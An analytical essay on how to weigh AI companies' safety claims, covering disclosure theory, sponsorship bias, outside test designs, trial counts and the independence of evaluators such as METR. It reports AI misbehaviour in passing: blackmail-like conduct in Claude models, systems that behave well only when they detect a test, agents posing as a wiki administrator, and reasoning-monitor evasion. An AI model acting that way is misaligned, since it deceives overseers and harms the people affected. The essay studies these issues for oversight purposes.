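*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and can be vague about the number, but cannot lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

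The same reasoning works for a safety test that an outside laboratory has scored from 0 to 100, if the developer can choose whether to publish the score. Suppose people at first assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50. Any developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. Only scores up to 50 remain hidden, so people lower their guess to 25, and developers with more than 25 publish. The guess falls to 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

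Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result and added a version that fits AI rather well. If a buyer can take in only a few facts out of many, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a company runs 40 safety tests and advertises five scores above 90, a reader should assume the other 35 scores are no higher than the lowest of those five.

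Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for full disclosure, both of which can fail for AI. First, the seller must always have the information, and buyers must know that it does. Second, disclosure must cost nothing.

A developer that publishes no test result may not have run the test. Suppose half of all models are unsafe, and developers run an accurate test on 60% of models, safe and unsafe alike, and publish only good results. A model with no published result then has a 71% chance of being unsafe, up from 50%, whereas it would certainly be unsafe if every model were tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AI companies disclose outside audits inconsistently, and that the documents they publish with new models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms. So it can be hard to tell whether an audit went badly or never happened.

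Companies can have a reason not to find out whether their products cause harm. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality headsets. They also said Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

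A developer can also have honest reasons for withholding information. Publishing the questions in a biology test could help an attacker, and publishing details of a training method could help a competitor. A developer can often avoid these risks by publishing the score without the questions, so these reasons are weaker if it withholds even the score.

The result also holds only if the audience is suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback about what the senders had withheld. Buyers of AI rarely get such feedback, so companies can probably stay quiet without much penalty.

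Grossman considered sellers whose quality is too hard to verify. Such a seller could offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a breakdown, and buyers should be suspicious of anything less than full cover. An AI company that promised to pay for any damage its model caused would be more believable than one that only said its model was safe. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depended only on the seller's quality, whereas harm from AI also depends on what users do. For the worst harms, the damage could also exceed the company's assets, which would make the promise nearly worthless.

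### How large the bias is where researchers have measured it

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsorship affects published findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and others, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

| What the review compared | Industry studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
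|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. The figure for harms, which is the most relevant to safety, is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

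The industry studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping participants or researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something those checks miss, which could include the choice of what to compare a drug with. Companies might also cause some of the gap by paying for trials of the drugs most likely to work, so the ratio doesn't measure the share of results that are wrong.

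Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, found a much larger effect. They had two independent assessors, who did not know the study's hypotheses, rate the quality of 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995, and they classified the authors by whether they had known ties to the tobacco industry. Authors with such ties had written 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was harmless.

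Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, and found that only affiliation with the tobacco industry predicted whether authors concluded that passive smoking is harmless. The odds ratio was 88.4. If 10% of unaffiliated authors reached that conclusion, about 91% of affiliated authors would. The confidence interval is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even at its lower end the figure would be about 65%.

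Tobacco companies could have produced this pattern without changing anybody's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. If a hundred scientists disagree with one another and a company pays for the work of the ten whose views it likes best, the literature shifts in its favour even though all hundred are sincere.

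Nobody seems to have published a study of whether researchers at AI companies reach more favourable findings about their employers' kind of AI than other researchers do. The nearest work, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, compares the topics that companies and universities study. It examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems after release. In a wider count, the paper found that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas of use.

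That shows which questions companies study, but not whether their answers are biased in their own favor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has begun to measure how often alignment papers report their results poorly, but so far it offers only a pilot coded by one person.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that since 2018, papers with industry authors at five AI conferences have given more of the details needed to repeat an experiment than academic papers have. This is to the companies' credit, but as the medical trials show, careful methods don't rule out bias in what researchers choose to test.

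### Why there is no standard discount

It is hard to justify discounting every AI company's results by the 1.27 from medicine. The tobacco figure is much larger, even allowing for the difference between a risk ratio and an odds ratio, so someone would first have to decide which industry AI resembles. The drug figure also averages over thousands of studies that asked roughly the same question, whether a treatment worked, whereas AI companies make a few very different claims, many of them forecasts.

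Discounting the claims of AMI, Anthropic and Meta by the same proportion for self-interest wouldn't help us choose between them, because the claims would stay in the same order. We can also discount only for interests we know about. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote an influential article on AI policy had commercial ties that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and a cofounder of World Labs.

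Counting papers is no safer. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that social media research with industry ties gets more citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Some of it may deserve the attention, since companies have the best data, but a reader who relies on widely cited work will read research with industry ties more often than they realise.

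A reader can assess each claim separately by asking how much more likely the company would have been to make it if it were true than if it were false. This usually means separating the part that others can check from the part that rests on the company's word.

| Claim | What rests on the company's word | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and similar conduct fell to about zero in newer Claude models (Anthropic) | Which audits it ran and how many it reported | How Claude behaves in scenarios that outsiders write |
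| The Jacobian lens reads words a model hasn't written (Anthropic) | The results from inside Claude | The results on open models, where a researcher at Google DeepMind replicated the core claims |
| A retrained gpt-oss was still weaker than o3 (OpenAI) | How hard its researchers tried | The weights, which anyone can retrain |
| Muse Wonder stayed closed partly for safety (Meta) | Its motive | Whether equally capable open models already exist |
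| Planning within guardrails is safer (AMI Labs) | Very little so far | The reasoning in LeCun's published papers |

Anthropic makes the first two claims and has a similar stake in each, but the replication makes the claim about the lens much more credible. Readers have to take almost nothing on trust from AMI for now, because its case still rests on argument rather than test results. Once AMI has a product and starts to report results, readers will have to trust it more, and they will need to know how many tests it ran.

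## What tests by outsiders could settle the claims

AMI Labs, Anthropic and the other developers making these claims would be easier to believe if they said in advance what result would prove them wrong, which they rarely do. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are already discussing who should audit the companies when nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

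Several of the disputed claims are narrower than that, and outsiders could test them with methods that exist today.

### Results that would count against each claim

Each claimant would also have to give up, before the test, the excuse that would otherwise explain away a bad result.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Excuse to give up beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning makes language models safer | Monitors catch a shrinking share of misconduct as models improve | "Our next training method will fix it" |
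| Guardrails make planners safer | The planner's log shows no violation, but a camera shows one | "The guardrail worked and only the world model was wrong" |
| Open weights strengthen security | Break-ins rise after a release by more than the existing trend, and repairs don't speed up | "The benefits will come later" |
| Closed deployment prevents misuse | Testers get as much harmful help from the service as from an open copy | "Our private data show that we catch most abuse" |

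For language models, an outside team could put each new model in situations where it might misbehave and have a monitor read its reasoning. The team would fix the rate of false alarms at, say, 1% and record the share of the misconduct that the monitor caught. A fall from 90% to 60% over two generations of models would count against the claim. So would a second monitor that caught just as much from the model's actions alone, because reading the reasoning would then add nothing.

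The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, recommends standard tests of this sort with published results. It doesn't recommend publishing the raw reasoning, because a company that expected the public to read it might train its models to make it look nice. That's a reasonable worry, but outside testers would then need private access to it.

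Suppose a planner controls a robot arm, and its world model loses track of someone standing behind a cupboard door. The planner predicts a gap of 60 centimetres and records no guardrail violation, while a camera shows a gap of 20. One such case would refute "safe by construction" if the promised limit was on the real distance. Refuting the weaker claim, that planners are safer than language models, would require evidence that planners broke rules more often than equally able language models did. The camera shouldn't feed the planner, because the test needs an independent measurement. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated evaluation is worth little if the evaluator isn't sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates, and checking a planner only against its own predictions is an extreme case.

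Zuckerberg's claim about power needs a different test from Huang's claim about security. After the American government ordered Fable 5 shut off in June, researchers could have asked its customers what they did next. If hardly any switched to an open model, open weights protect people's independence less than he suggests. If most of those who switched rented the model from the same two or three cloud companies, they came to depend on those companies instead of on Fable 5's developer.

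To test closed deployment, outsiders could pose as ordinary customers, ask for help with harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and count how often they succeeded before the company banned them. Other testers would try the same tasks with an open copy of the same model. Meta's Muse Spark comes close to allowing this comparison, since Meta has sold access to one version and published the weights of another.

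### A fair contest between the designs

A contest between a planner and a language model would need tasks that both can do, which for now probably means controlling a robot. It could work like this:

1. An outside group writes household tasks for a robot arm and ten safety rules in ordinary language. Both camps get the rules and some practice tasks, but the final tasks stay sealed.
2. Each camp builds the best system it can for the same arm, with the same cameras and computing budget. One camp turns the rules into guardrails. The other can use instructions, further training and monitors.
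3. The organisers set the time limit and difficulty so that both systems complete about 80% of a set of harmless tasks.
4. Both camps sign a public protocol that fixes the main measure, the number of trials and what each side will concede after each possible result.
5. The organisers run the sealed tasks in random order. Judges who don't know which system was in control decide from outside cameras whether it broke a rule.
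6. The organisers publish every result, including the runs that went wrong for technical reasons.

The third step would probably cause the most argument. An arm that doesn't move breaks no rules, so a weak planner could easily look safer than a capable language model. But slowing down the stronger system might change how safely it behaves. The organisers should repeat the test at several levels of difficulty and report how many tasks each system completed without breaking a rule.

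The choice of tasks could also decide the winner. Presumably LeCun would want the robot to clear a dinner table, and Anthropic would prefer something closer to office work. It would be fair to let each side propose half the tasks, provided that both systems could attempt all of them. Even so, testers would learn little from kitchen tasks about agents that write software and use the internet, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened in that kind of work.

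AMI has no product to test yet, but university researchers could run a pilot with a published JEPA planner and an open language model. This would at least show whether the protocol works.

### How many trials it would take

Suppose one system breaks a rule in 1% of tasks and the other in 2%. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level). Each system then needs

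n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 2,300. On average the judges would see 23 violations by one system and 46 by the other. Rarer violations need far more trials, even when one rate is still double the other:

| Violation rates | Trials for each system |
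|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | about 235,000 |

These numbers assume that the trials are independent, but 23 trials in each of 100 kitchens are less informative than 2,300 trials in different kitchens. If results from the same kitchen have a correlation of 0.05, the 2,300 trials are worth only about 1,100 independent ones. Testers would therefore learn more by adding kitchens than by repeating tasks in the same one.

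A smaller test can set an upper limit on one system's violation rate. A system that broke rules 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a violation. After 300 clean trials, the organisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

Neither test settles the risk of a rare catastrophe. A violation rate of 1% would mean 10,000 violations a day for a system that does a million tasks a day. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million tasks, the organisers would need about three million trials without one, and the disaster would have to be possible in every trial. Nobody would allow that outside a simulation, and a simulation may lack whatever would cause the disaster in real life.

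More trials make the measured rate of rule-breaking more precise, but they don't correct it if the system behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a system detects 90% of tests and breaks no rules in them, but breaks a rule in 10% of all other tasks. The measured rate will be 1%, while the rate in ordinary use could be 10%.

Testers can reduce this problem by slipping sealed tasks into a system's ordinary work. They can also suppress its internal signs that it suspects a test, as Anthropic did with Claude, but this requires access to the model's internals. Today's planners presumably can't recognise a test, but their engineers can still tune the guardrails to the practice tasks, so the final tasks have to stay sealed.

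### Counting harm before and after a release

Outsiders could test claims about release policy by counting break-ins before and after a developer publishes a model's weights. Because crime rises and falls for many other reasons, they would also need to count a kind of break-in that the model doesn't make easier.

Suppose a new open model is good at attacking unpatched servers but gives little help to criminals who log in with stolen passwords. Investigators record 400 attacks of each kind a month in the six months before the release, then 520 server attacks and 460 password attacks a month in the six months after it. Password attacks rose by 15%, so we would have expected about 460 server attacks a month without the release. The other 60 a month are the estimated effect of publishing the weights, if the two kinds of attack would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can check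 whether the two grew at the same rate in earlier years.

Outsiders could compare open with closed release by tracking attacks after each, since a new ability usually appears in a closed model some months before an open one. If attacks rose by 10 a month after the closed release and by 60 more after the open one, the closed developer's controls were probably preventing a lot of harm. If the figures were reversed, keeping the later model closed would have achieved little. But defenders make repairs between the two releases, which makes open release look safer than it is. A lag of only about three months also leaves little time to measure the effect of one release before the next.

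None of this works without better incident reports, which would need to include:

- the date of the harm as well as the date when someone discovered it;
- the model and version, or "unknown", and how investigators identified it;
- whether the attacker could have done the same thing with older tools;
- cases in which defenders used a model to stop or investigate an attack.

Most of the reports should come from victims and their insurers, since developers' own counts would miss most misuse of open models.

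When a harm is reported late, researchers can mistakenly count it as happening after a model's release. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board and, on 26 May, began posing as one of its administrators. The public learned of this around the start of September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months. If a report of misuse took that long, researchers counting by publication date would place a crime from May after Kimi K3's release in July.

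According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force told AI labs in October to report incidents. That should help with incidents the labs can see, but not with crimes committed using downloaded models.

This method is of little use for studying biological attacks, which are so rare that the count would probably be zero both before and after a release. Trials with novices are more useful there.

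### Who counts as an outsider

An evaluator is independent to the extent that it has the access it needs, doesn't rely on the developer's money, chooses its own questions and can publish the answers. If any one of these conditions is missing, the others may not be enough. For example, an evaluator that has full access but no right to publish can't reassure anyone else.

| | METR at Anthropic | Government institutes | Auditors due by 31 December |
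|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Extensive internal data, but no hands-on use of unreleased models | Anything with open weights, and closed models largely by agreement | Still to be settled |
| Funding | No fee, but free use of models | Public money | The companies that hire them |
| Choice of questions | METR's own | The institute's, within its government's priorities | "Model safety", in the White House's words |
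| Freedom to publish | Conclusions, but not most of the key evidence | Broad, apart from dangerous details | No publication date among the commitments |

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what an outside group can achieve and what limits it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staffing.

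They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

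Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say when redactions mattered, which is a valuable protection because readers at least know that something important is missing. But they have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Other laboratories can't check METR's estimate, whereas in the telephone dispute any laboratory could check a device against the published limits.

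Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions it marks, no company removed information important to its conclusions.

METR's most useful finding for judging Anthropic's claims concerned the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

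The public wording understated the acceleration, though it was not necessarily false. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might well imagine a factor of 1.4. Only someone who had seen both versions could have caught the difference, and METR's review came out nearly three months after the report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous risk report but found the evidence for it inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer to a survey question as a "no".

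Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't check Anthropic at all. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

That conclusion seems too strong, since METR has publicly faulted two of the company's risk reports in one year. The point about access is harder to answer. Amodei has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors. An evaluator that wants an AI company to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism.

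In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic could therefore let METR publish a conclusion but withhold the reasons for it.

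Open weights give an evaluator more independence than any contract can. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, of which METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The three it did without a company's involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which both publish weights. That is a point in favour of openness, even for someone who thinks open release is more dangerous overall.

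### Institutes and hired auditors

Government institutes can pay their staff without a developer's goodwill. But they have their own interests, so a joint test by the American and British institutes, such as their test of Kimi K3, is more convincing than a test by either one alone. The British institute has also published an embarrassing account of its own test, in which Claude attacked a real software project. This is good evidence that the institute can publish bad news. An institute from a country with no leading AI company would make a useful third partner.

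Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, but the dated commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

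When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to change how factories got their pollution audits. Some factories kept hiring their own auditors. For others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had someone recheck part of their work. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

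The six companies could copy the Gujarat audits by paying into a common fund and letting a third party assign the auditors. But the Gujarat auditors were measuring smoke against a legal limit, and AI auditors have no agreed measure of model safety. Without one, an honest auditor may not know what to check.

Auditors hired to monitor each company's safety also won't determine which design or release policy is safer unless someone asks for a comparison. AMI Labs, Moonshot and Z.ai did not make the commitment, so the audits won't cover LeCun's planners or the strongest open models.

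### Getting rivals to agree on a test

Psychologists have tried to settle disputes by having opponents design a study together, a method called adversarial collaboration. One of the earliest and most successful examples was published in 1988. Gary Latham had found that people performed equally well whether they were assigned a goal or helped set it, while Miriam Erez had found that helping set the goal made a large difference. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments and discovered that Latham's instructions had explained the reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez's had only stated the goal.

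Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth reached a similar agreement in 2023. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that daily happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, and Killingsworth had later found no such limit. Working with Barbara Mellers as mediator, they found that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth of people. Each had been partly right, which made the result easier to accept.

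It has been harder to change people's minds about large theories. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions that should distinguish the theories, and independent laboratories tested these on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, yet the leading supporters kept their views. One of them was Stanislas Dehaene, who later commented on Anthropic's Jacobian lens. Kahneman, who had spent decades promoting this kind of collaboration between rivals, said in a 2022 lecture that people rarely change their minds about things that matter to them.

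The closest attempt in AI had the same outcome. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them debate for weeks. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and ought to change their minds. They expected even one of the best, about what evaluators such as METR would find, to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

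Nobody seems to have counted how often adversarial collaborations change the participants' minds. In these four cases, the opponents came to agree when they were disputing a specific result, but not a whole view of the mind or the future. A contest over how often a robot arm breaks ten written rules is closer to the dispute between Latham and Erez, which was about a specific result. LeCun and Leike might still disagree about which kind of AI will be safe in 2035, but customers and regulators could compare the result with what each had signed.
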